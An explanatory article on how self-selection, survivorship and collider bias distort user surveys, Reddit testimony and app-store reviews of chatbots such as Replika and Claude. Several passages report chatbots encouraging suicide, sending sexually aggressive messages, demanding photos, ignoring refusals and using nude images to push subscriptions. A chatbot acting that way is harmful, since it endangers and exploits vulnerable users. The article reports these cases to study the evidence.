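# Selection bias in user-reported benefits and harms of conversational AI

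## How can honest reports from chatbot users add up to a false picture?

Conversational AI is software that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude handle almost any task, from writing code to giving relationship advice. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 24% and 49% of users turn to chatbots for their mental health, depending on the survey. Some of these people credit a chatbot with getting them through a bad year, while others, or their families, blame one for a breakdown.

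Accounts of this kind make up much of the evidence on whether chatbots help or harm, but they can mislead even when they are honest. They come from people who chose to use a chatbot, and mostly from those who kept using it and then chose to speak. The result is selection bias, a systematic error that arises because the people or records studied differ from those the conclusion is about. A systematic error skews results in one direction and does not average out as more accounts are collected. Selection bias that arises from people's own choices is called self-selection.

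### Taking up, continuing, being counted

Selection starts before the first message, because people who want to talk to a machine differ from people who do not. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments that pull the choice apart from the chatbot. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, whatever the person had asked for, and each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation well above those who got a human. People who had wanted a human and got the AI rated it about the same as a human listener on empathy and enjoyment, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies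 were equally empathic in both cases, at least as another language model scored them. So a survey of people who already seek emotional support from AI could find, truthfully, that they prefer it to a human listener, and the finding would still fail for people who would rather talk to a person. (The human listeners here were strangers, so the experiments do not tell us how an AI compares with a friend.)

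Survivorship bias is the error of judging a chatbot by the people who still use it, or still answer surveys, when others have left. This bias can be large. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots, which left 331 people, 28% of the original group, who could report as current users.

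The picture also depends on who gets an experience recorded, whether by answering a survey, writing a review, filling in a form or seeing a doctor who makes a diagnosis. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that a support group had gathered through its website, 95 from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to them. Loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognises a belief as possibly mistaken or a symptom of illness, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. People without insight may not report their own delusions because they don't see them as delusions, or relatives may write in about the more severe or conspicuous cases. Either way, a form open only to users would have produced a different picture from one open only to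 people close to them.

Researchers also select which reports to study. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, began with 895,600 posts from the discussion site Reddit and ended with quotations from 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers. Their keyword filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery. This was a sensible way to study overreliance, and they rule out using the results to estimate how common it is. Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles about benefits and warn readers not to conclude that chatbots are mostly harmful. A reader who sees only the headline findings of such studies could still easily draw the wrong conclusion.

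Selection bias is different from misremembering or lying. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979), a catalogue of errors in medical studies, separates sampling biases from measurement biases, and faulty recall is a measurement bias. In one study it cites, 28% of mothers whose pregnancies had ended in fetal death or malformation reported taking drugs that neither earlier interviews nor health records could confirm, compared with 20% of mothers after normal pregnancies. Similarly, a person who has had a breakdown may search months of chats for warning signs, while a contented user never looks. Saved conversations can correct faulty memories and identity checks can catch invented reviews, but selection bias would be just as large if everyone remembered perfectly and told the truth.

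### What reporting rates do to the numbers

The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Divide users into groups according to what the chatbot did for them, and call the fraction of a group that reports its reporting rate. Then:

**Share of reports that are positive = (share of users helped × their reporting rate) ÷ (the same product, summed over all groups)**

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot. It helps 10% of them, harms 5% and makes no difference to the other 85%. Of the users it helped or harmed, 4% report their experience, compared with 0.2% of those it didn't affect. Everyone who reports tells the truth. In the last two columns of the table, the only change is that 12% of harmed users report, perhaps because a lawsuit or a news story has prompted them to come forward.

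| Effect of the chatbot | Users | Reporting rate | Reports | Share of reports | Reports if harmed users report at 12% | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 52% | 400 | 34% |
| Harmed | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 26% | 600 | 51% |
| No difference | 85,000 | 0.2% | 170 | 22% | 170 | 15% |

A slim majority of reports describe help in the first version and harm in the second, although the chatbot and its effects are the same in both.

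The first version also exaggerates both help and harm. Helped users make up 52% of reports but 10% of users, and harmed users make up 26% of reports but 5% of users. Both shares of reports are about five times too high, because a group's share of reports equals its share of users multiplied by its reporting rate and divided by the average reporting rate, which here is 0.77%. The 85% of users for whom nothing happened are underrepresented. Other reporting rates exaggerate only one side. If only 0.2% of harmed users report, because the rest are too ill or ashamed, harm falls to under 2% of reports and help rises to 69%. If instead only 0.2% of helped users report, because the rest have moved on with their lives, harm rises to 51% and help falls to 5%.

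Nobody can work out how common help and harm are from the reports alone. Harm could be ten times as common as help and still produce the same 400, 200 and 170 reports. This would happen if the chatbot helped 2% of users and harmed 20%, and if reports came from 20% of those helped, 1% of those harmed and about 0.22% of the rest.

These rates are hypothetical, but unequal reporting is common. Sackett cites a postal survey about smoking among United States veterans, in which 85% of non-smokers returned the questionnaire within 30 days but only 67% of cigarette smokers did. That gap appeared even though the researchers had chosen whom to ask. Reporting rates could differ far more when people respond to an open invitation to describe their experiences with a chatbot.

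### Why a larger sample does not cure the error

Collecting more reports does not remove the bias. If the example had ten million users, with the same effects and rates, it would produce 77,000 reports, and help would still account for 52% of them. The conventional margin of error would shrink from about 3.5 percentage points to about 0.35, so the estimate would look more precise but be just as wrong.

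Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found this problem in COVID-19 surveys by comparing them with official vaccination counts, a check that surveys rarely have. One survey recruited people through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people that Ipsos, a polling firm, recruited from randomly sampled postal addresses was off by 4 points. In April the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* documents the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses missed by 37 points on average and one with 2,700 missed by 14.

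The reason lies in a formula that Bradley and colleagues use to take the error apart:

**Error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ**

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who responded. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person ends up in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population, a measure of how much people differ. Under random sampling ρ is close to zero. Under self-selection it may not be, and the middle term magnifies any correlation. In the chatbot example ρ is only 0.123, which most researchers would call weak. But the middle term is 11.35 and σ is 0.3, so the product is 0.42, the gap between the true 10% and the reported 52%. Going from 100,000 users to ten million doesn't change this gap, since n grows in step with N. Extra reports help only when they come from a larger fraction of the population, or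 from people who previously didn't report.

A biased source can also misstate change over time, as the vaccine surveys did. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 by May. Reweighting, which gives more influence to respondents from underrepresented groups, only partly corrected the error. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Bradley and colleagues concluded that such gaps could explain only some of the error. The problem is worse for chatbots, because nobody keeps an official count of the people they have helped.

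### The missing comparison

So far we have treated whether the chatbot helped each user as a known fact, but in reality even the user doesn't know. Someone who feels better after three months with a companion chatbot knows that their mood has improved, but not how they would have felt without the chatbot. That alternative is called the counterfactual. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual, and only the actual outcome ever takes place. Many people presumably start using a companion chatbot at a low point, and some of them would have recovered anyway. When they say "I got better", the statement is true, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect.

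Comparing users with nonusers introduces confounding, which mixes the chatbot's effect with that of something else that drives both use and outcome. Loneliness is the obvious candidate. If lonely people use chatbots more and are also more depressed, users will look more depressed than nonusers even if chatbots have no effect. Poor mental health can also lead to chatbot use rather than result from it. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A single study with two measurements hardly settles the matter. But of the 36 articles on dependence in their review, 19 correlated answers collected at one moment, which cannot distinguish the two directions.

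Confounding can just as easily make a product look good. In an example from Sackett, 7 of 66 heart attack patients who joined an exercise programme had another heart attack, compared with 18 of 64 who did not join, which looks like strong protection. When researchers randomly assigned patients to training or light recreation, the benefit disappeared: 28 of 387 in the training group had another heart attack, compared with 21 of 366 in the recreation group. Most likely, people fit and motivated enough to join an exercise programme were already at lower risk. People who adopt a wellness chatbot and keep using it may resemble them.

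### Links that exist only in the sample

A less familiar problem than confounding, which starts from a common cause, can arise when two things have a common effect, even without confounding. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins do not influence each other, but their results are linked among the tosses that ring the bell, because if one coin shows tails, the other must show heads.

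The bell is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases where a collider takes a particular value, which statisticians call conditioning on it, can create a link between its causes. The resulting error is collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts this with confounding, where bias can arise because the analyst fails to condition on a variable. An analyst of volunteered reports can't avoid conditioning on a collider, because the collider is being in the sample, and people outside the sample have left no data.

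The classic version comes from hospitals. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned that two diseases can appear related among patients merely because both affect who becomes a patient. Decades later Sackett and colleagues tested the idea on household interviews, which covered people in and out of hospital alike:

| Condition | People interviewed | Of these, in hospital in the past six months | Admission rate |
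|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease and disease of the bones or joints | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Disease of the bones or joints only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |
| **Relative odds** | **1.06** | **4.06** | |

Relative odds compare the odds of one disease in people with and without the other, and a value of 1 means no link. The first pair of diseases had practically no link in the general population but seemed strongly linked among people who had been in hospital, because having both roughly tripled the chance of admission. For a second pair of conditions, the relative odds fell from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 in hospital. The hospital figures rest on very few people (five with both conditions in the first pair, one in the second), so their exact size means little. Small numbers don't explain the reversal, though, and a similar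 one appears in other research. The Catalog of Bias entry *Admission rate bias* summarises work by Krumkamp and colleagues, who compared children who had salmonella infections with two different control groups. Malaria looked protective against salmonella when the controls were uninfected children (odds ratio 0.4) and harmful when they were children with other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9).

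Self-reports collected by app have been similarly unstable. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, discuss a British symptom-tracking app whose users volunteered their data. People who took ACE inhibitors, a common blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms of infection. The odds ratio had been above four in an earlier, smaller batch of data, and the drug looked mildly protective among users who had taken a test. The app's researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the link. Patients who worry about their health and people who feel ill both have reasons to open a symptom tracker.

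The same thing can happen with chatbots. Imagine 10,000 users, of whom a fifth chat for hours every day and a fifth are in severe distress, with no connection between the two. 400 people have both traits, 1,600 are only heavy users, 1,600 are only distressed and 6,400 are neither. A support group asks users to send in accounts of their experiences. One in ten of those with both traits writes in, because they suspect a connection, and one in a hundred of everybody else does. The group receives 40, 16, 16 and 64 accounts. Among the heavy users who wrote, 71% are in distress, against 20% of the others, so heavy use looks dangerous. Now suppose that either trait alone is enough to make one person in ten write in. The group then receives 40, 160, 160 and 64 accounts. Only 20% of the heavy users who wrote are in distress, against 71% of the others, so heavy use looks protective.

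## What can surveys and testimonials of current users show?

The obvious way to learn what a chatbot does for people is to ask its users. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. That figure has become much more widely known than the evidence behind it.

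### The Replika survey

The survey dates from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. At the time, Replika combined a language model with scripted dialogue, some of it written by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. The researchers emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika users and offered a $20 gift card for completing a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes. Respondents had to be students, be at least 18 years old, and have used the app for more than a month.

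Email invitations went to randomly selected users, but recipients chose whether to take part. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, one user posted an invitation from Replika itself that advertised "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". Someone who was fed up with the app would probably not have spent an hour on the study. The article by Maples and colleagues gives no response rate, so the 1,006 participants could be most of the people invited or a small fraction.

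The respondents were unusually lonely. On a standard scale, 90% of them counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, whereas earlier research had found that 53% of US students were lonely. About 63% described at least one benefit, most often that Replika was a friend who was always available and didn't judge. Few complained. One person felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five worried that paid upgrades would make its support unaffordable.

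### What is the 3% a percentage of?

The 30 accounts came up unprompted, so the survey answers one narrow question well and leaves several more interesting ones open.

| Question | Who would have to be in the denominator | What the survey tells us |
|---|---|---|
| How many respondents volunteered that Replika stopped a suicide attempt? | The 1,006 respondents | 3.0% |
| How many respondents would say so if someone asked? | The 1,006 respondents | Probably more than 3.0% |
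| How many suicidal users credit Replika with stopping them? | Users who considered suicide | Unknown, because nobody counted them |
| How many of all Replika users credit it? | Everyone who has used Replika | Unknown |
| How many attempts did Replika prevent? | The same users, with and without Replika | Unknown |

The entry rules excluded minors, people who weren't students, and anyone who gave up on Replika within a month, perhaps after a bad experience. Most importantly, the sample could not include users who died by suicide after Replika failed to help them or made them worse.

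The estimate also depends on the students who ignored the email. Suppose it reached 10,060 eligible students and one in ten answered. The share of eligible students who would credit Replika could then be as low as 0.3%, if none of the nonrespondents would, or as high as 90%, if all of them would. The upper figure is absurd, but the responses don't rule it out. The usual margin of error, about one percentage point either way, does not include this uncertainty.

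People who repeat the figure tend to leave out these limits. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, gives it as 3% of "Replika users", under a heading about population-level reach. Maples and colleagues put the number of Replika users at almost 25 million, so 3% would be about 750,000 people, but the survey found 30. The wording has also shifted, since the abstract says Replika halted suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), while the 30 statements are about attempts.

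Even for those 30 people, the survey cannot establish that Replika saved a life. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most attempts are not fatal. Without Replika, some of the 30 might have called a friend or waited until the night was over. Others may owe their safety partly to the crisis line that Replika pointed them to. A net count of lives saved would also have to subtract any users whom Replika pushed towards suicide, and a survey that relies on volunteered remarks from survivors is a poor way to find them.

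Dismissing the figure would also be a mistake. Thirty people credited Replika with helping them through suicidal thoughts, although no question asked about this, and one called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Feelings of depression were also more common among the 30 (23%) than among other respondents (6%), as one would expect if these people were in real trouble. These reports are good reason to run a proper trial, and for a company to think hard before abruptly changing a companion that people in crisis rely on.

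The study's answers date from 2021, so they could not reflect later changes to Replika. 404 Media reports that in 2023 users complained of sexually aggressive messages, and that the company then cut off erotic roleplay so abruptly that moderators of a Replika forum posted crisis hotlines for distraught users. Replika's founder was nonetheless citing the study on podcasts in 2024 to promote the app.

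### Why the survey cannot test an effect

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, name the survey by Maples and colleagues when they discuss earlier research. They call it an "overwhelming problem" that such correlational results do not allow a rigorous test of whether companions reduce loneliness, for example because selection effects are likely. (They went on to run experiments of their own.)

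The 90% loneliness figure has several possible explanations. Lonely people may be more likely to download Replika, to stay for a month, or to spend an hour describing it. Replika may also make people lonelier, or it may have left them less lonely than they were, but still lonely. Any of these could produce a very lonely sample, and Maples and colleagues write that they can't tell whether loneliness drew their respondents to the app. They also warn that selection bias in survey responses needs more study before anyone draws conclusions about efficacy.

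The same caution applies to what respondents said about their human relationships. Excluding the 30 respondents, 23% said that Replika stimulated those relationships, 8% said that it displaced them, and 69% reported neither. The ratio of almost three to one in Replika's favour therefore describes only the minority who reported either effect, which adds a second round of selection within the questionnaire.

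### Who finishes a questionnaire?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) tried to measure this second round. They asked people on Reddit and in professional networks how satisfied they were with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. In the main wave, 129 people finished the survey and 108 stopped partway. The paper reports that 81.4% of those who finished were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who didn't, and suggests that engaged users are more willing to complete a long survey.

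The difference in daily use between people who finished (81.4% of 129) and those who stopped (28.7% of 108) appears to come mostly from missing data rather than self-selection. Those percentages equal 105 and 31 people, or 136 daily users in total. The paper's table of respondents also shows exactly 136 daily users, but among only the 171 people with complete background data. If all 129 finishers are among the 171, only 42 of those who stopped are, and 31 of these 42 (74%) were daily users. The 28.7% apparently counts the other 66 people who stopped, whose habits nobody recorded, as if they were not daily users. The remaining gap between 81% and 74% could easily be chance in groups this small.

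So the comparison doesn't show whether light users drop out or stay. The check on satisfaction has the same weakness. Only 20 of the 108 people who stopped rated ChatGPT. They gave it 3.50 out of 5 on average, and people who finished gave it 3.83, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The make-up of the whole sample is better evidence of heavy-user skew. Four in five of the people who described their habits used AI chat tools daily, as might be expected in a survey that circulated in online communities about AI. Daily users of ChatGPT gave it an average rating of 3.89, and less frequent users 3.28. Because there were 114 daily users and only 25 less frequent ones, the overall average was 3.78. If only one in five had been daily users, the same ratings would average 3.40. As Awan and colleagues point out, people who find a tool unsatisfying may use it less, so a survey that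 reaches mostly heavy users will tend to reach mostly satisfied ones.

### Different ways in, different users

How a survey recruits people can change its picture of who uses companion chatbots. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used one at least weekly for a month or more. They recruited through CloudResearch Connect, an online service where people sign up to take part in studies, and removed incomplete responses. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason for starting, and companionship made up only about 12% of the reasons. This contrasts with the Replika survey, whose student respondents were very lonely. The two surveys covered different apps, which probably explains part of the contrast, but the Replika survey also recruited from the app's mailing list rather than from a research service. Neither survey shows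 what companion chatbot users in general are like.

Liu and colleagues aimed for 385 participants, the number that gives a five-point margin of error at 95% confidence. The calculation is standard, but it assumes a random sample.

Liu and colleagues' main result is close to null. Longer sessions went with slightly greater loneliness (a correlation of 0.10), and the link was no longer statistically significant in a model that also included personality, social network size and problematic use, such as use that a person struggles to control. Liu and colleagues suggest that long sessions may lead to problematic use, which in turn may worsen loneliness. If they are right, holding problematic use constant removes part of the effect of long sessions on loneliness, so the result from that model does not show that long sessions have no effect.

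Restricting the survey to regular users may hide an effect too. Suppose people become regulars either because they are lonely or because chatbots fascinate them. The regulars who aren't lonely will then mostly be enthusiasts, who may well have long sessions. This is collider bias again, and it could mask a real link between long sessions and loneliness or even reverse it. The survey would also miss users who grew more confident, made friends and left, and users who left because they were lonelier than ever.

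The survey is more convincing as evidence that users vary. One cluster, 18% of the sample, had long sessions and signs of problematic use but below-average loneliness. Another, 14%, had similar levels of problematic use and was very lonely. Heavy, even compulsive, use therefore doesn't always go with loneliness. The percentages apply only to the 404 people surveyed.

### Eighty thousand interviews

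For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 81% said AI had taken a step towards the future they hoped for. The question was whether AI had "ever" taken such a step, so a single instance was enough for a yes.

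Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it. The interview also asked about hopes before concerns. The formula for reporting rates shows how much the selection of interviewees could matter. If account holders who would say yes were twice as likely as the others to accept the interview, the true share among account holders would be 68%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 59%. If disappointed users were instead twice as likely to accept, the true share would be 90%. The number of interviews, eighty thousand, doesn't help determine which of these figures is closest to the truth.

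Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the interviews, found that only 3% of respondents reported neutral or negative effects on their productivity, but 42% gave no clear indication of the effect. Anthropic notes that active users who are willing to take a survey may be more likely than the average user to report productivity gains.

Selection bias can affect comparisons within the sample as well as overall percentages. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't fully explain this, because the corresponding ratio for other pairs of hopes and fears was as low as 1.6. This is a fair response to concerns about the interview's design, but it doesn't address who agreed to take part. People with strong and mixed feelings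 about confiding in a chatbot may have been especially eager to discuss them.

### Testimony on Reddit

Surveys at least begin with a list of people or an identifiable invitation. On Reddit, people choose when to post, and nobody knows how many others had a similar experience but didn't post about it. Namvarpour and colleagues collected teenagers' posts from 3,523 Reddit users, who could be a large or tiny share of the teenagers with such experiences.

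This makes it impossible to weigh favourable testimony against unfavourable. When 404 Media searched a Replika forum for "suicide", it found several users with screenshots of their companions encouraging suicide. Subtracting these cases from the 30 students who credit Replika with saving their lives would be meaningless, because the screenshots and the survey answers reached the public at different, unknown rates. The same user can also report both benefit and harm. One told 404 Media that Replika had really helped with depression, until the companion one day became sexually violent.

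Counting posts over time is also an unreliable way to measure changes in harm. After Replika removed erotic roleplay, more users were presumably in distress, but they also had a shared grievance and an audience for it, which may have made them more likely to post.

### Asking the general population

A probability sample, in which every member of a population has a known chance of selection, avoids many of these problems. Researchers can draw one by, for instance, picking postal addresses at random. A survey of this kind of sample reaches current users, people who tried a chatbot and stopped, and people who never tried one. It can estimate how many people use chatbots, how many have quit, and what share of each group reports benefit or harm. Some people will still refuse to answer, but the error is usually smaller than with an open invitation, as it was in the vaccine surveys.

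Surveying the general population is expensive, so researchers turn to an app's mailing list instead. Suppose 5% of adults use a companion chatbot and 3% of those users would credit it with stopping a suicide attempt. A survey of 1,000 adults would then include 50 users and, on average, one or two people who would report this benefit. To expect 30 such people, researchers would need 20,000 respondents.

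Companies can partly reduce selection bias by picking users at random from their own records. Anthropic (2026) has begun a monthly survey that invites a small random sample of people whose personal Claude accounts are at least two weeks old. People can still decline, and those who have abandoned Claude are unlikely to see the banner inviting them. But the company knows whom it invited and holds usage data, so it could check whether heavy users accept more often than light ones.

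A survey of current users cannot measure a chatbot's effect, however well it samples them, because it cannot show how they would have fared without the chatbot. Even a perfect census of Replika users could count only the people who believe that Replika helped them.

### Finding what nobody thought to measure

Testimony is most useful for showing what kinds of benefits and harms occur. Selection can make a rare experience look common, but if the accounts are honest, even a few can show that a kind of benefit or harm exists.

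Some of the teenagers' posts describe feeling guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, even though the writers knew the companion was artificial. Others describe a model update or an outage as losing someone, and some users kept biographies of their companions and copies of old conversations so that they could restore the companions. A standard loneliness scale has no item for any of this. In the Anthropic interviews, a user in South Korea said they had lost a friend because they confided in Claude instead, and a mute user in Ukraine described building a text-to-speech tool with Claude to chat with friends at nearly normal speed.

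Bystanders can report harms that users don't notice in themselves. Educators in the same interviews were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had seen firsthand that AI weakened people's thinking, presumably in their students. Students whose essays are improving may not report this harm.

Once some users have reported a possible effect, researchers can ask everyone about it, including people who would never have raised it themselves. Given what the 30 Replika users reported, researchers could next survey users about whether they have thought about suicide while using the app, and whether their conversations made them more or less likely to act on those thoughts.

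## What do app-store reviews measure?

App-store reviews come only from people who complete a long process, and others drop out at every stage. The reviews look more useful than Reddit posts because each has a star rating and there are enough of them to count. Google Play's US store held 154,315 English reviews of Replika by October 2023.

### How a review comes about

People have to install an app before they can review it, and they mostly install apps they expect to like. Marketing researchers call the resulting skew towards good ratings purchasing bias. It may be weaker for a free chatbot because sceptics can try it without paying, but they can also delete it after five minutes without reviewing it.

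To leave a review, a user must keep the app long enough to have something to say, and often long enough to see a request for a rating. Developers choose when to ask, and Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises them to do so "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction with your app", such as just after completing a task. The sample code in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* waits until a user has finished the same process four times, on the grounds that experienced users give better feedback. Google also tells developers to wait, but forbids them to ask "Do you like the app?" first, which would let them send only happy users to the store. By these standards, a good time for a companion chatbot to ask might be the end of a long, warm conversation. A user who deleted the app after a creepy first chat would never see the request.

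Finally, people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than people who found the app all right, which is called under-reporting bias. Together, the two biases produce a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found a high degree of polarity on most of them.

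Ratings could peak at both ends because customers really are either delighted or furious, or because those with moderate opinions may be less likely to post. Telling these explanations apart requires the opinions of customers who didn't write a review. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses private survey ratings from 389,789 guests of a hotel group. The group invited a random quarter of these guests to post a public review too, and the others could still post one on the hotel's website without an invitation.

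Among guests who were not invited to review, very dissatisfied people (4 out of 10 or lower) made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of reviewers. Among invited guests, people who had given a perfect 10 made up 35% of survey takers and 43% of reviewers. Invitations encouraged guests with moderate opinions the most, which made the spread of ratings more representative. But the average rating was too high by about the same amount with or without an invitation.

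One reason may be that reviewers rate less harshly in public than in private. Among reviewers who had privately given 2 out of 10, equivalent to one star, 40% of the uninvited ones posted two stars or more, compared with 4% of the invited ones. The uninvited reviewers could see the hotel's existing average as they wrote, and Karaman concludes that they adjusted their ratings towards it. This adds a measurement bias to the selection bias.

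Chatbot reviews could easily be less representative than these hotel ratings. Hotel guests usually finish their stay, and the hotel group invited guests at random rather than waiting until they seemed happy. Even so, the private ratings came from a self-selected group, because only about 2% of guests answered the survey.

Fake and paid-for reviews are a separate problem. Google's *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* bans both fake reviews and rewards for genuine ones. In 2025, Apple processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews and blocked nearly 195 million as fraudulent (Apple, 2026), but nobody knows how many fakes got through.

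A star rating also reflects more than a chatbot's effect on the user, and many negative reviews are about technical problems. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, found that performance problems such as crashes and freezing came up most often in the reviews it checked.

### Do lonely reviewers show that the app works?

De Freitas and colleagues tried to get closer to the chatbot's effect by looking at what reviewers wrote. De Freitas and colleagues collected App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps up to early 2024, and trained a language model to pick out the reviews that mentioned loneliness. (This is Study 2 in their 2024 working paper, which supplies the numbers below, and Study 1 in the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026.)

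| App | Reviews | Share that mention loneliness | Average rating, loneliness mentioned | Average rating, other reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 14,440 | 19.5% | 4.73 | 3.96 | 0.77 |
| iGirl | 1,560 | 5.4% | 4.62 | 4.01 | 0.61 |
| Simsimi | 13,880 | 4.0% | 4.65 | 3.78 | 0.87 |
| Chai | 6,528 | 1.7% | 4.32 | 3.56 | 0.76 |
| Cleverbot | 1,911 | 1.4% | 4.08 | 2.98 | 1.10 |
| ChatGPT | 8,627 | 0.4% | 4.83 | 4.10 | 0.73 |

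The percentages describe reviews, not users. ChatGPT's 0.4% doesn't show that its users are rarely lonely, since people may review it as a tool for work or study even if they also use it for other things. Replika and ChatGPT had almost identical average ratings, 4.11 and 4.10, so the average doesn't show how differently people write about the two apps.

Replika's gap of 0.77 stars may exist because the app relieves loneliness and grateful users rate it higher, as some reviewers say. Lonely people might also rate any chatbot more generously, perhaps because they have fewer alternatives. One Cleverbot user wrote that it was "only fun for lonely people but it's fun".

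The other apps offer a rough test. The gap is almost the same for Replika, a dedicated companion, as for ChatGPT. If it measured how well an app relieves loneliness, it would probably be clearly larger for Replika. The result fits somewhat better with the idea that lonely reviewers rate generously, but ChatGPT's figure is based on only 35 reviews that mention loneliness, and ChatGPT may relieve loneliness too.

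Reviewers' choice of words could also produce a gap. People may mention loneliness mainly when it has eased. Someone who downloaded Replika out of loneliness and found it dull might just write "boring". That review would then be counted with those that don't mention loneliness and would lower their average rating.

Lonely people whom the app didn't help may also have left without writing a review. A second language model classified 89.2% of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness as positive. If Replika pleased 80% of its lonely users, those users would have to be about twice as likely as the rest to write a review mentioning loneliness to produce this figure. If it pleased half, they would have to be about eight times as likely, and if it pleased a fifth, about 33 times.

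To show up in these reviews as a disappointed lonely user, someone has to keep the app long enough to form an opinion, decide to review it, and mention loneliness. If disappointed users were a third as likely as pleased ones to get through each of these steps, the combined ratio would be 27. A ratio of 33 is therefore less extreme than it sounds next to the hotel data, in which very dissatisfied guests wrote reviews at about twice the average rate. So we can't tell from the reviews whether Replika helps most of its lonely users or a small minority.

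In their working paper, De Freitas and colleagues urge caution about the ratings, "as there is no evidence of causality", and suggest that lonely users may simply give higher ratings. The abstract of the journal version calls the review study "correlational evidence". De Freitas was less careful in a newspaper article, reprinted by To Vima, that treats a higher rating as a sign of a more effective app. The article also says that 4% of ChatGPT reviews mentioned loneliness, ten times the figure in the paper.

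The article relies partly on a comparison between apps. Among the five companion apps, those whose reviews mentioned loneliness more often always had higher ratings. A perfect match between the two rankings, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 60 times. But five apps are very few, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Cleverbot and Simsimi reuse messages from earlier users, while the other three generate new ones. Adding ChatGPT lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.43. Leaving it out was reasonable because it isn't a companion app, but a pattern that depends so heavily on one exclusion is weak evidence, and the experiments in the same paper are much better.

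### The same app, searched for harm

Reviews of Replika look very different to someone searching for complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, studied reviews in which users objected to sexual behaviour by the chatbot. They started with Google Play reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Reviews remaining | Number | The final 800 as a share of these |
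|---|---|---|
| All English reviews | 154,315 | 0.5% |
| Without very short and long reviews | 102,585 | 0.8% |
| Negative in tone | 35,105 | 2.3% |
| Flagged by a language model as harassment complaints | 1,040 | 77% |
| Confirmed by human readers | 800 | 100% |

The 800 complaints describe a chatbot that demands photos, ignores the word "no" and uses blurred nudes to sell subscriptions. Nearly nine in ten of the App Store reviews that mention loneliness describe a patient friend. Both sets of reviews can be honest. The two studies used different stores, but the contrast comes mainly from how each study selected its reviews. A study that keeps only negative reviews excludes satisfied users, however many there are.

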